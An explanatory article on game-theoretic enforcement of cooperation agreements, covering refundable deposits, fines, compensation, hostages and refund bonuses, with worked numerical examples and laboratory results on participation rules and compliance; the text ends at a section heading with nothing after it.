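# Outside enforcement of agreements in cooperation games: refundable deposits, paid enforcers and when they are worth their cost

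## Why a promise to cooperate needs someone to enforce it

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. For example, countries that share an atmosphere would all gain from cleaner air, but each would rather let the others pay for it. People can usually see the problem and often agree to cooperate, but each of them still gains by breaking the agreement. An outside party can remove that gain, for instance by holding a deposit from each person and refunding it only to those who keep their word. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how large a deposit or fine must be, who will agree to it and when it is worth its cost.

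### Two games in which defection pays

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

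Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R; if both defect, each gets P. A lone defector gets the temptation payoff T and the lone cooperator gets S. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. The examples that follow use one set throughout, the running game:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
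|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 1 | S = −1 |
| **Player defects** | T = 2 | P = 0 |

In this game, a player who cooperates gives up 1 (the cost c) so that the other player gains 2 (the benefit b). Defecting earns a player 2 instead of 1 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so a player can choose it without predicting what the other will do. Two players who reason like this get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

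The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Each of n players decides how much of their money to put into a common project. Each unit costs its giver 1 and returns m to every player, the giver included, where m lies between 1/n and 1. The giver therefore loses 1 − m on every unit, whatever the others contribute, but the group as a whole gains because m is more than 1/n. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, state the result for players whose costs and benefits differ: contributing nothing is each player's best choice whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if all contributed in full.

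With four players, 10 units each and m = 0.5, each player ends with 20 if all contribute everything and 10 if nobody contributes. One player who holds back while the other three contribute everything ends with 25, and a lone contributor ends with 5. Many papers describe the same game as a pot that the experimenter multiplies and splits evenly. In that version, m is the multiplier divided by n, so the multiplier here is 2. The running game is also a small public goods game, because its four payoffs result when two players each give either nothing or 3 units and m = 2/3.

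### What a promise changes

If both players in the running game promise to cooperate, their payoffs don't change. A player who believes the other's promise can still earn 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating, while a player who doubts it expects 0 from defecting and −1 from cooperating. The promise also doesn't help anyone tell an honest partner from a dishonest one, because a player who plans to defect gains from the other's cooperation and so has a reason to promise too. In the public goods game, a player who promises to give still loses 1 − m on each unit given.

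Traulsen and Hauert (2008) recount in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that early game theory dealt mainly with players who stick to their agreements, and that in the 1950s attention moved to games in which players can break them. Theorists call a promise with no penalty behind it "cheap talk".

Real people are more reliable than this. Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, offered online workers a small sum, or a larger one if they promised to pay part of it back later. Those who then kept it all faced no penalty. Across three studies with 4,453 participants, between 61% and 98% kept their promises. In the first study, 95% of those who had typed "I promise" returned the 5 cents, against 33% in a group that had promised nothing. The sums were small, though, and the money went back to the experimenters, so nobody had to fear that a partner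 would cheat first. When the stakes rose tenfold, to a promised repayment of one dollar, the share of promises kept fell from 98% to 89%. Outsiders guessed, on average, that only 58% of promises in the first study would be kept, which suggests that even a sincere promise may not reassure the person who receives it.

Enforcing a promise to return money does little to encourage trust if the promised amount is small. In an experiment reported in *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one player sent money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the receiver, who had declared beforehand how much would come back, decided what to return. Receivers could return less than they had declared unless a computer carried out the declaration automatically. This enforcement alone did not lead senders to send significantly more. They did so when two receivers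 also had to compete for the money, which raised the amounts declared.

Most models in this field leave out conscience and assume that a promise alone doesn't affect behaviour. That assumption is too pessimistic for small favours between individuals, but it is safer when a lot of money is at stake or when the parties are states that answer to no common authority.

### Three things an outside party can do

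The choice changes only if something changes the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling described commitment in these terms in 1960. According to the summary in *A commitment account of norm externalisation* (Khan, 2025), people commit themselves by making an action worse for themselves or handing control to somebody else, and by letting the other side know. Suppose anyone who promises to cooperate in the running game and then defects loses 2. Defecting now earns 0 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperating still earns 1 and −1, so cooperating is the better choice in both cases.

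A commitment here means an agreement, made before the game, to cooperate in it, with a stated consequence for breaking the agreement. An outside party, the enforcer, applies that consequence. An agreement can fail because people decline to join it (a failure of participation) or because they join and then break it (a failure of compliance). The arrangement cost ε is the cost of setting up the agreement and having it enforced.

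One way to enforce an agreement is to have each player give the enforcer a refundable deposit D before the game. Players who keep the agreement get their deposit back, and those who break it lose it. Because the enforcer already holds the money, it doesn't have to collect a penalty afterward. In Gerber and Wichardt's scheme, the agreement takes effect only if every player pays the deposit. Otherwise, the enforcer returns all the deposits and the players play the ordinary game. The enforcer may keep a fraction φ, the fee share, to cover its running costs.

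An enforcer of this kind needs little power. It has to see who cooperated and refuse to refund those who did not, which Gerber and Wichardt consider far easier than collecting fines afterwards. It can even leave the players to prove that they contributed. But it must be reliable. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an intermediary will stick to a refund rule fixed before play begins, but does not assume any commitment by the players themselves. The drawback is that players need the cash in advance.

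**Collecting compensation.** A player who breaks the agreement compensates the partner who kept it, and pays only after the breach. In the model in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013), one player proposes a deal and pays the cost of arranging it. If the other accepts and then defects, the defector owes the proposer compensation, δ. If the other declines, the two do not play and both get 0. Nobody has to put down a deposit, but the enforcer needs a court's power to take money from someone who has already profited from cheating and doesn't want to pay. If the enforcer sometimes fails to collect, the expected compensation falls in proportion, so a δ of 4 collected half the time is worth 2 on average.

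Compensation differs from punishment as researchers usually model it. Han and Lenaerts (2016), in *A synergy of costly punishment and commitment in cooperation dilemmas*, contrast it with peer punishment, in which a player makes no agreement beforehand and, after being cheated, spends some of their own money to reduce the cheat's payoff. Peer punishment can fall on people who never agreed to anything, and the victim recovers nothing.

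An enforcer with its own money can pay people for cooperating or fine them for defecting. In Han (2021), *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, the enforcer has an incentive budget of u per player. A share α rewards people for joining the agreement. The rest is spent either on rewarding those who keep it or on fining those who break it, and a fine of 1 costs the enforcer as much as a reward of 1. Rewards require funds and good information, and fines also require the power to coerce. The players who join share the cost of arranging the agreement, but the model takes the incentive budget as given. In practice, somebody has to fund it. If the players do so in advance, the scheme is pool punishment, and it invites second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave others to pay for enforcement.

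### Would rational players keep to it?

Researchers judge such arrangements by two methods. In equilibrium analysis the players are rational, know the payoffs and expect the others to be rational too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Agreements unfold in stages, however, since people first decide whether to join and only then decide how to play, so the usual test is stricter. In a subgame perfect equilibrium no player gains by departing at any point of the game, including points that the players reach only after someone has deviated. The stricter test rules out agreements that rest on bluff, such as a threat to abandon a project when carrying out the threat would hurt the person who made it. Where a game lasts several rounds, players also value later payoffs less: a payoff one round away counts γ times as much as the same payoff now,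 with γ between 0 and 1. (Many papers write this discount factor as δ, the letter used here for compensation.)

### Would it spread by imitation?

Full rationality requires each player to think about what the other thinks about what the first one thinks, which Traulsen and Hauert regard as unrealistic even for two people. Evolutionary analysis does not assume full rationality. In it, players from a large group meet in pairs, each with a fixed strategy. Players copy the strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread.

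The usual copying rule comes from Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, who borrowed its formula from statistical physics. Pick one player at random, and pick another as a possible role model. The first player adopts the second's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (role model's payoff − own payoff))).

The intensity of selection, β, sets how much payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, a player copies the role model half the time, whatever the payoffs. At β = 0.1, a common choice, a player copies a role model who earns 1 more than they do 52.5% of the time, and one who earns 10 more 73% of the time. Players therefore sometimes copy someone who earns less than they do.

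It is uncertain how well this model describes people. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* reported that players were more likely to switch to another strategy the more its most successful user had earned, and that they also switched spontaneously, both of which fit the model. But Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, pointed out that there was little or no evidence that people in such games imitate more successful players.

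Players in the model also switch to a random strategy now and then. If these switches are rare enough, the whole population settles on one strategy before the next switch, and the new strategy then either dies out or takes over. Its chance of taking over depends on the payoffs. If payoffs make no difference, the chance is 1 in N for a population of N players. We can calculate the share of time that the population spends using each strategy over the long run from these chances for every pair of strategies. Most results in the evolutionary papers are shares of this kind.

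Two shortcuts save much of the calculation. Write π(A,B) for what strategy A earns against strategy B. A is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread against it. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), this requires that for every other strategy B either π(A,A) > π(B,A), or the two are equal and π(A,B) > π(B,B). A is risk-dominant over B if it does better when the two are equally common:

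π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B).

In a large population, this inequality also means that a single A player is more likely to take over a population of B players than a single B player is to take over a population of A players.

Without enforcement, defection is stable in the running game because a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 while they earn 0. Cooperation is unstable because a lone defector among cooperators earns 2 while they earn 1. Defection is also risk-dominant, since its payoffs against a cooperator and a defector sum to 2 + 0 = 2, compared with 1 − 1 = 0 for cooperation. With 100 players and β = 0.1, the values that Han and colleagues use, a single defector takes over a population of cooperators about 10% of the time, while a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors about four times in a million.

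Now let everyone be party to an agreement to cooperate, and let an enforcer fine a player who breaks it, but only when a partner who kept it complains. If both break it, nobody complains. The fine lowers what a breaker earns against a keeper and changes nothing else. For the same 100 players the formulas give:

| Fine | Stable strategies | Keeping pays if keepers exceed | Risk-dominant strategy | Long-run time spent keeping |
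|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | breaking | never pays | breaking | 0.004% |
| 1.5 | both | 2/3 of players | breaking | 7% |
| 2 | both | 1/2 of players | neither | 47.5% |
| 3 | both | 1/3 of players | keeping | 99% |

The threshold of 2 agrees with the condition that Han and Lenaerts derive for punishers when punishing costs them nothing. Equilibrium analysis and evolutionary analysis often give the same answer, but with a fine of 1.5 they give different ones. Two rational players who each expect the other to keep the agreement have no reason to break it. But a population that learns by copying will spend 93% of its time breaking it, because keeping the agreement gives a higher payoff only once two thirds of the players already keep it.

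## How a refundable deposit makes a single agreement binding

Gerber and Wichardt designed their deposit scheme for parties that no court can compel, such as states negotiating over the climate. They described it in their 2007 working paper and published a later version as *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (2009).

### The two stages

Suppose five people play a public goods game. Each starts with 20 units, and every unit anyone gives returns m = 0.4 to each of the five. They agree to give g = 10 each.

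In the first stage, each player decides whether to pay a deposit D to a neutral institution, without knowing what the others will do. The institution then announces who has paid. If all five have paid, they play a second stage, in which anyone who gives the full 10 gets the deposit back and anyone who gives less loses all of it. If anyone has not paid, the institution returns every deposit and the five play the ordinary game, in which each does best to give nothing.

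To find out how large the deposit must be, start with the second stage and suppose that everyone has paid. Keeping the agreement costs a player (1 − m)g, whatever the others give. A player who breaks it might as well give nothing, because giving 9 forfeits the deposit just as giving 0 does. Breaking the agreement therefore saves (1 − m)g and costs D, and keeping it is better if

D > (1 − m)g.

In the example, the deposit must exceed 0.6 × 10 = 6. With a deposit of 7, a player ends up with these amounts:

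| Number of others who give 10 (the rest give 0) | Player gives 10 | Player gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 29 |
| 2 | 22 | 21 |
| 0 | 14 | 13 |

Contributing is better by 1 in every row, so a player who has paid the deposit doesn't need to trust the others in order to contribute. In the first stage, each player can foresee this and compares the 30 they get if everyone pays and contributes with the 20 they get if the agreement fails. No player can gain by deviating at either stage, so it is a subgame perfect equilibrium for everyone to pay and contribute.

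A deposit just below the threshold achieves nothing. With a deposit of 5, all five players would break the agreement after paying, and each would end up with 15. Anyone who foresaw this would refuse to pay. A deposit far above the threshold does no harm in this model, since those who keep the agreement get the full amount back.

Gerber and Wichardt prove the result for players who differ. If contributing a unit costs player i an amount aᵢ and brings that player a benefit mᵢ, and the agreement requires a contribution of gᵢ, the deposit must exceed (aᵢ − mᵢ)gᵢ. Each player must also gain from the agreement as a whole, so mᵢ times everyone's total contribution must exceed aᵢgᵢ.

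Suppose each unit still costs 1 and all five players still agree to contribute 10 units. A player with a benefit of 0.7 per unit gains 25 from the agreement and needs a deposit above 3. A player with a benefit of 0.3 gains only 5 and needs a deposit above 7. The players with the least to gain must therefore put down the most money, which could make the terms hard to negotiate. A player with a benefit of 0.2 gains nothing and has no reason to join unless the others ask for less. If they ask for 5 units instead of 10, that player gains 4 and needs a deposit above 4.

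### What the players can afford

While the institution holds the deposits, the players also need money for their contributions. A player with endowment e can therefore take part only if D + g is no more than e. Since D must be at least (1 − m)g, this gives

g ≤ e/(2 − m).

At the limit, a player is indifferent between keeping and breaking the agreement, so in practice g has to be slightly lower. In the example, the players can agree to give at most 12.5 each, with deposits of 7.5, which would leave each with 32.5. If they could all give their whole 20, each would have 40.

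The limit is tighter when each player gets back little of what they contribute, as is common in large groups. If m is 0.05, a contribution of 10 requires a deposit of more than 9.5, and players can promise only about half of what they own.

Gerber and Wichardt suggest reaching an ambitious target in steps, with the refund from one step paying for the next. Players who have given 12.5 get back 7.5, which they can use to give about another 4.7 and put down a deposit of 2.8. This brings their total contribution to 17.2, and a third step raises it to 18.9. The method works even when nobody can spend the benefits of the public good, as with clean air, but everyone has to join again at each step. Salizzoni and colleagues extend the idea to deposits that players build up over many rounds.

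### Whether everyone will pay

Paying the deposit looks safe because the institution returns the money if anyone else refuses, leaving the player with 20, the same as if they had refused too. If the other four pay, paying raises the player's payoff from 20 to 30. Paying is therefore never worse than refusing and sometimes better, which game theorists call weak dominance.

The agreement can still fail even though paying is weakly dominant. If two or more players refuse, none of them can rescue the agreement by paying alone, so none has a reason to switch. The five players can pay or refuse in 32 combinations, of which 27 are equilibria. Everyone pays in one of these, and at least two players refuse in the other 26, which produce no cooperation. In the remaining five combinations, a single player refuses and would gain 10 by paying. Gerber and Wichardt reply that only the equilibrium in which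 everyone pays has each player using a dominant strategy at both stages. That is a good reason to expect it, but players who are sure the agreement will fail lose nothing by refusing.

The rule that everyone must pay prevents free riding. If four players went ahead without the fifth, the fifth would end up with 36 because of their contributions, compared with 30 inside the agreement. But the four would also gain from going ahead, since each would have 26 instead of 20. A player who expects them to go ahead has a reason to refuse, so the scheme works only if everyone believes that one refusal will end it. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested deposits in the laboratory with agreements that formed once enough players joined.

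Now suppose that the institution keeps the fee share φ of every deposit, whether or not the agreement takes effect. Two conditions must then hold:

D(1 − φ) > (1 − m)g

mng > g + φD

The first condition makes players keep the agreement. They lose the fee either way, so breaking the agreement costs them only the rest of the deposit. The second condition makes the agreement worth joining, because it requires each player's share of the benefits to exceed the contribution and the fee combined.

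With a deposit of 7 and a fee share of 0.1, the fee is 0.7, which leaves 6.3 to be refunded. The first condition holds because 6.3 is more than 6, and the second because 20 is more than 10.7. Each player ends up with 29.3, while someone who broke the agreement alone would have 29. If the fee share rose to 0.15, the refund would be only 5.95, which is less than 6, and everyone would break the agreement even though each would gain 8.95 if all kept it. The institution could fix this by requiring a larger deposit, if the players could afford it.

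The fee also changes which outcomes are equilibria. A player who pays when someone else refuses now loses 0.7 for nothing, so only two equilibria remain: everyone pays or nobody does. Both are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone is worse off by 9.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. A small fee therefore makes both cooperation and failure stable once players expect them.

Paying now benefits a player only if the others pay too, but the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. A player who pays gains 9.3 if the other four all pay and loses 0.7 otherwise, so paying is worthwhile if the chance that all four pay is above 7%. If the four decide independently, each must be at least 51% likely to pay. In a group of twenty with the same fee and the same gain from cooperating, each of the others would have to be 87% likely to pay.

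### Assurance contracts and refund bonuses

Crowdfunding sites also refund people's money, but for a different reason. They mostly use assurance contracts, as Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) explain in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*. People pledge money to a project, and the organiser collects it only if the pledges reach a target. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund.

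The first stage of the deposit scheme resembles an assurance contract, since players get their money back if anyone refuses to pay. But when an assurance contract succeeds, the organiser spends the pledges on the project, so contributors have no later promise to break. In the deposit scheme, the contributions are still to come once everyone has paid the deposit, and the deposit gives players a reason to make them.

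If the contribution is money, an assurance contract that requires everyone to join is better than a deposit. The institution could collect the contributions in the first stage and return them if anyone refused. Nobody would need spare cash for a deposit, so the five players could each give all 20 and end up with 40. A deposit is useful when people cannot hand over their contribution in advance, as with cuts in carbon emissions, an example Gerber and Wichardt give.

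Assurance contracts can also fail because everyone expects them to. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) describes a remedy that the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed in 1998, called the dominant assurance contract, or refund bonus. If the campaign misses its target, those who pledged get their money back plus a bonus. It is then no longer an equilibrium for nobody to pledge, because anyone could pledge and collect the bonus. When the project needs a pledge from every member of a group of similar people, a suitable bonus makes pledging the best choice whatever the others do.

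The same remedy would work for deposits. Suppose the institution in the example charges its fee of 0.7 but promises 1 to everyone who pays if someone else refuses. A player who pays into a failed agreement now gains 0.3 instead of losing 0.7, so paying is better than refusing in every case. If all five pay, the institution owes no bonuses. At worst, four pay and one refuses, and the institution owes 4 but has collected only 2.8 in fees.

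Cason and colleagues tested bonuses on assurance contracts in the laboratory. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, and each member privately learned its value to them, which was between 20 and 100. In some groups, members who pledged in the first half of the campaign received a 20% bonus on those pledges if the campaign failed. The success rate of these groups was more than 1.5 times that of groups without a bonus. Some of their campaigns still failed and the organiser had to pay the bonuses, but the gains from the additional successes covered the cost.

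### Deposits compared with fines

A player who expects to lose 7 for breaking an agreement has the same incentive whether the 7 is a deposit or a fine, but the enforcer still has to collect the fine. If the enforcer collects only half the time, the fine in the example must exceed 12 instead of 6. The enforcer also can't collect from someone who has nothing. Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a contractor without the assets to pay damages may be unable to make a bargain, and that a company's legal "right" to be sued is valuable because it lets the company make believable promises.

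Agreements between states are harder to enforce because states may have plenty of money but answer to no authority that can seize it. In *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, McEvoy (2013) argues that penalties among states must be large enough to deter cheating and that the parties must believe someone will impose them. A deposit can meet both requirements, which supports Gerber and Wichardt's view that it requires less force than a fine.

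They see a further advantage in leaving depositors to prove their contributions, since an authority that imposes fines usually has to prove the breach itself. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the institution still needs good evidence. Suppose it wrongly refunds a player who broke the agreement with probability x, and wrongly withholds the deposit of a player who kept it with probability y. Breaking the agreement then costs (1 − x)D on average and keeping it costs yD, so keeping it is better if

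(1 − x − y)D > (1 − m)g.

Both mistakes weaken the incentive equally. If each happens 10% of the time, the deposit in the example must exceed 7.5, and with a deposit of 8 an honest player loses 0.8 on average. The players can't deposit more than 10 each, because they need the other 10 for their contributions, so the agreement fails if x and y together reach 40%. Asking depositors for proof reduces x but tends to increase y, the mistake that takes money from people who kept their word.

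Some promises are hard to check. Schelling gives the example of a country that agrees to stimulate its exports "as much as possible". Many things affect exports, so nobody can tell from the figures how hard the government tried. The parties may have to agree on something they can measure, such as a specific increase in exports, and accept that a country could lose its deposit through bad luck.

The institution must also refuse refunds when every player asks for one. If all five players break the agreement, each loses 7 and would like it back. If they expect the institution to refund them in that case, a player who thinks the others will break the agreement does better to break it too, and end up with 20, than to contribute alone and end up with 14. Keeping the agreement is then no longer the best choice whatever the others do, so the players again have to trust one another.

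Schelling saw a similar weakness in bets. A house buyer might strengthen their bargaining position by betting a third party $5,000 that they won't pay more than $16,000. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet binds the buyer only if the third party is hard to reach or won't renegotiate.

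The main disadvantage of a deposit is that it ties up honest people's money. A fine costs nothing to those who keep their word, while the deposit scheme in the example locks away 35 to secure contributions of 50. Delaying the refund adds to the cost and can remove the incentive to contribute. Suppose the refund arrives one round after the contribution, and players value money received a round later at γ = 0.85 of its present value. When they decide whether to contribute, the deposit of 7 is worth only 5.95 to them, less than the 6 they would save by giving nothing. In their published version, Gerber and Wichardt avoid this problem by having the institution refund each deposit as soon as the player contributes. Players still go without the money between paying the deposit and contributing, which is why Salizzoni and colleagues call a single payment at the outset the most expensive way to provide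 security.

### Hostages

People handed over valuable things as security long before there was a theory about it. Schelling notes that people once exchanged hostages to back their promises. He also describes a kidnapper who wants to release a prisoner but fears the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner could confess to something shameful, or do it in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could retaliate if the prisoner talked.

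Later researchers turned this into a formal model, and *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) surveys their work. One player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour or abuse that trust. Before the first player decides, the second may post a hostage, which is anything they would not want to lose, and they forfeit it if they abuse the trust. The hostage is binding if it is worth more to its owner than T − R, the gain from abusing trust. In the running game, this gain is 2 − 1 = 1. The deposit condition gives the same figure when we write the running game as a public goods game with m = 2/3 and contributions of 3. *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) tested predictions from such a model in several experiments, and the results broadly supported it.

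A hostage can be something other than money. In Raub's main example, an employer wants to train a new employee but worries that they will leave. The employee can agree to repay some of the training costs if they leave, or can buy a house near the workplace. Both make leaving more expensive, but only the repayment compensates the employer. Buying the house may also be a sign that the employee doesn't expect offers from elsewhere, because people who do have more to lose by settling down. Deposits in Gerber and Wichardt's scheme carry no such information, because the model assumes that all the players are equally ready to cheat.

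Raub also points out that in the simplest hostage model, people would willingly post a hostage of any value, since they are certain to get it back. The basic deposit scheme has the same odd implication. Once people can lose the hostage through no fault of their own, for example because the employee falls ill, they will limit what they risk. In the deposit example, if the institution wrongly withholds 10% of honest players' deposits, a deposit of 100 would cost an honest player 10 on average. That is the whole gain from the agreement, so even a rich player would refuse to post a larger deposit.

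A buyer can get a lower price by posting a hostage, a deposit that the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) considers a supplier who must invest in special equipment before knowing whether the buyer will go through with an order. Suppose the equipment costs 10, making the product costs another 20, and the buyer later learns the product's value, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge about 35.5 to break even, and the buyer cancels whenever the product is worth less than that. If the buyer posts a hostage of 10, the price falls to 30, and the buyer cancels only when the product is worth less than the 20 it costs to make. The buyer's average gain rises from 20.8 to 22.

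The supplier values money as much as the buyer does. This makes money seem the ideal hostage here, but Williamson warns that it also gives the supplier a reason to provoke a cancellation, or to claim to have bought equipment that it never bought. He says that a king who loves two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage should send the ugly one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her.

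Gerber and Wichardt's 2007 model avoids this problem between the players by having a neutral institution hold the deposits, so no player profits when another forfeits one. But if the institution may keep forfeited deposits, it has the same reason as Williamson's supplier to rule that someone broke the agreement.

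## How many must join: deposit agreements in the laboratory

An agreement needs a participation rule, which sets how many must join before it takes effect. Gerber and Wichardt's deposit scheme requires everyone to join. The convention protecting the north-east Atlantic likewise needed every country on its shores, but the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, needed 55 parties, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) report in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* that very few environmental treaties lack a participation rule.

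### The gain from staying out

Take the earlier example of five players with 20 units each, in which every unit given returns 0.4 to all five and members of the agreement give 10. Suppose the deposit is large enough that members keep their word, and that outsiders give nothing. If exactly the required number join, the players end up with these amounts:

| Members required | Each member | Each outsider | Whole group |
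|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 32 | 130 |
| 4 | 26 | 36 | 140 |
| 5 | 30 | none | 150 |

Without an agreement, each player has 20 and the group has 100. If only two players made an agreement, each of them would have 18, so at least three must join for the members to gain. In general, k members gain if km is more than 1.

Suppose the rule requires three members and four have joined. Any one of them could leave without ending the agreement and would be 6 better off, saving the contribution of 10 and losing only the 4 it returned to them. So in equilibrium, either exactly the required number join or the agreement fails. When membership is exactly the required number, anyone who leaves ends the agreement and gets only 20. The leaver then loses 2 if the rule requires three members, 6 if it requires four and 10 if it requires all five.

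Requiring all five players to join an agreement prevents free riding and also settles who has to join. If three are enough, ten different trios could form it, and every player prefers a trio that leaves them out. If too many players wait for others to join, nobody gets anything.

The drawback of requiring all five players to join is that one refusal blocks the agreement. A player might refuse out of spite or confusion, or because the terms don't suit them, and the other four would each miss out on the 10 they could have gained. An agreement that needs only three members can still form after two such refusals. It is unclear from theory which problem is worse, so Gerber and colleagues predicted that strict and lenient rules would produce the same number of agreements.

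### Four out of four, or three

They tested this on 196 students in Hamburg, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player had 20 units per round, and each unit given returned 0.4 units to every group member. There was no deposit. Members of an agreement automatically gave all 20 units, so the experiment isolated the decision to join. If all four joined, each ended the round with 32 units. If three joined and the outsider gave nothing, the members ended with 24 units each and the outsider with 44.

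Some groups needed all four members to join, and others needed only three. The remaining groups first tried for four and, if that failed, tried again with a threshold of three.

| Rule | Four joined | Three joined | Any agreement | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | – | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three are enough | 9% | 35% | 44% | 9.3 |
| Four first, then three | 35% | 18% | 53% | 12.4 |

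The lower threshold did not produce more agreements (the differences in the "any agreement" column are not statistically significant). Agreements that needed only three members were usually smaller, and outsiders gave only 2.5 units on average, so average contributions were significantly lower than under the rule requiring all four.

Groups that needed only three members did little better than if each player had decided whether to join by tossing a coin. Joining raises a player's payoff by 4 if exactly two of the others join and lowers it by 12 if all three do. When everyone joins with probability one half, the first case is three times as likely as the second, so the two effects cancel and nobody has a reason to change. Joining at that rate would produce an agreement of three in 25% of rounds and an agreement of four in 6%, compared with the 35% and 9% that the students achieved.

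Resentment may also have played a part. A member of a three-player agreement ends up 20 behind the outsider, and someone who minds that gap more than they value the gain of 4 would rather have no agreement. In the groups where three were enough, students were less likely to join after a round in which an agreement of three had formed. But a third of rounds ended in such an agreement, so many students must have been willing to put up with a free rider.

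A weakness of the deposit scheme is that it works only if everyone believes that one refusal will end it. Students in the groups with a second attempt knew that the group could go ahead without one of them. They were less willing to join at the first attempt, and agreements of four formed in 35% of rounds instead of 57%. The second attempt made up much of the loss, and the drop in average contributions from 13.6 to 12.4 was not significant. However, a second attempt is usually allowed in order to increase the number of agreements, and it did not do so here.

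### When members can break their word

In their 2013 experiment, Cherry and McEvoy had players pay a real deposit when they joined an agreement. The refund rules followed Gerber and Wichardt's scheme, but some agreements could take effect without every player joining. When the agreement required everyone, groups earned almost as much as they possibly could. When it required only some players, the deposits were far less effective and in some cases disruptive. A deposit encourages members to comply but gives outsiders no reason to join.

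An earlier experiment shows how a partial agreement can leave its members no better off. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, studied agreements whose members paid for an enforcer. They put 160 students into groups of ten and reshuffled the groups after each of 13 rounds. Each student started a round with 8 experimental dollars and could produce one unit of a good, which cost its producer 7 and gave everyone in the group 3. Three producers were enough to make an agreement worthwhile, since each would spend 7 and receive 9.

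Paying the enforcer cost each member another 8.08, which raised the smallest worthwhile agreement to six members. The enforcer checked each member with a probability of 80% and fined anyone caught not producing 6. The expected fine was therefore 4.8, while breaking the agreement saved only 4. Theory predicted that agreements with a paid enforcer would be larger, since they needed more members to cover the cost, and would therefore provide more of the good. The opposite happened:

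| Conditions | Members required | Agreement formed | Members who complied | Average units produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic compliance, cost 7 | 3 | 96% | all | 4.10 |
| Automatic compliance, cost 15.08 | 6 | 62% | all | 3.81 |
| Paid enforcer | 6 | 54% | 68% | 2.46 |
| Paid enforcer | 10 | 88% | 71% | 6.31 |

The second and third rows have the same costs and threshold, but cheating was possible only in the third row. The chance to cheat reduced output by more than a third.

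An agreement of the smallest worthwhile size has no margin for cheating. If one of six members fails to produce, the five who do earn 7.92 each, less than the 8 they would have earned without any agreement. In the experiment, members who complied in these agreements earned 7.67 on average, while outsiders earned 21.06. When all ten had to join, up to four could cheat and the other six would still earn more than they would without an agreement. Members were about equally honest under both rules, but requiring everyone to join raised output from 2.46 to 6.31 because agreements formed more often and were larger.

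McEvoy and colleagues called the amount of cheating a puzzle and suggested that enforcement may need to be stricter than theory implies. The weak incentive to comply may explain some of the cheating. A cheat had a 20% chance of gaining 4 and an 80% chance of losing 2, an average loss of only 0.8, and some people will take that gamble. When cheats are certain to lose a deposit, there is no gamble to take, which may be one reason Cherry and McEvoy's groups did so well when everyone had to join.

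Surprisingly, groups of ten got everyone to join in 88% of rounds, while the Hamburg groups of four managed 57%. The most likely reason is that McEvoy and colleagues let students see, during the minute they had to decide, how many others had joined, refused or not yet chosen. A student who saw that nine had joined knew that the agreement depended on their own choice, and that it would pay 23 instead of 8 if everyone complied. The Hamburg students chose without knowing what the others were doing. For the groups of ten, the agreement was also worth more relative to what students would have had without it. Countries can usually see who has ratified a treaty, so in this respect the groups of ten are the better model.

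Aakre, Helland and Hovi (2016), in *When does informal enforcement work?*, also gave players two ways to free ride, by not joining or by joining and not complying. Here the players themselves could pay to punish one another. Letting them punish only members who broke the agreement did not improve compliance. When they could also punish those who stayed out, compliance rose significantly and they were willing to spend more on punishment. Aakre and colleagues conclude that the well-known finding that punishment increases cooperation holds only where people have to take part.

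This fits the deposit experiments, in which penalties for members worked well only when nobody could gain by staying out.

### Deposits too small to deter

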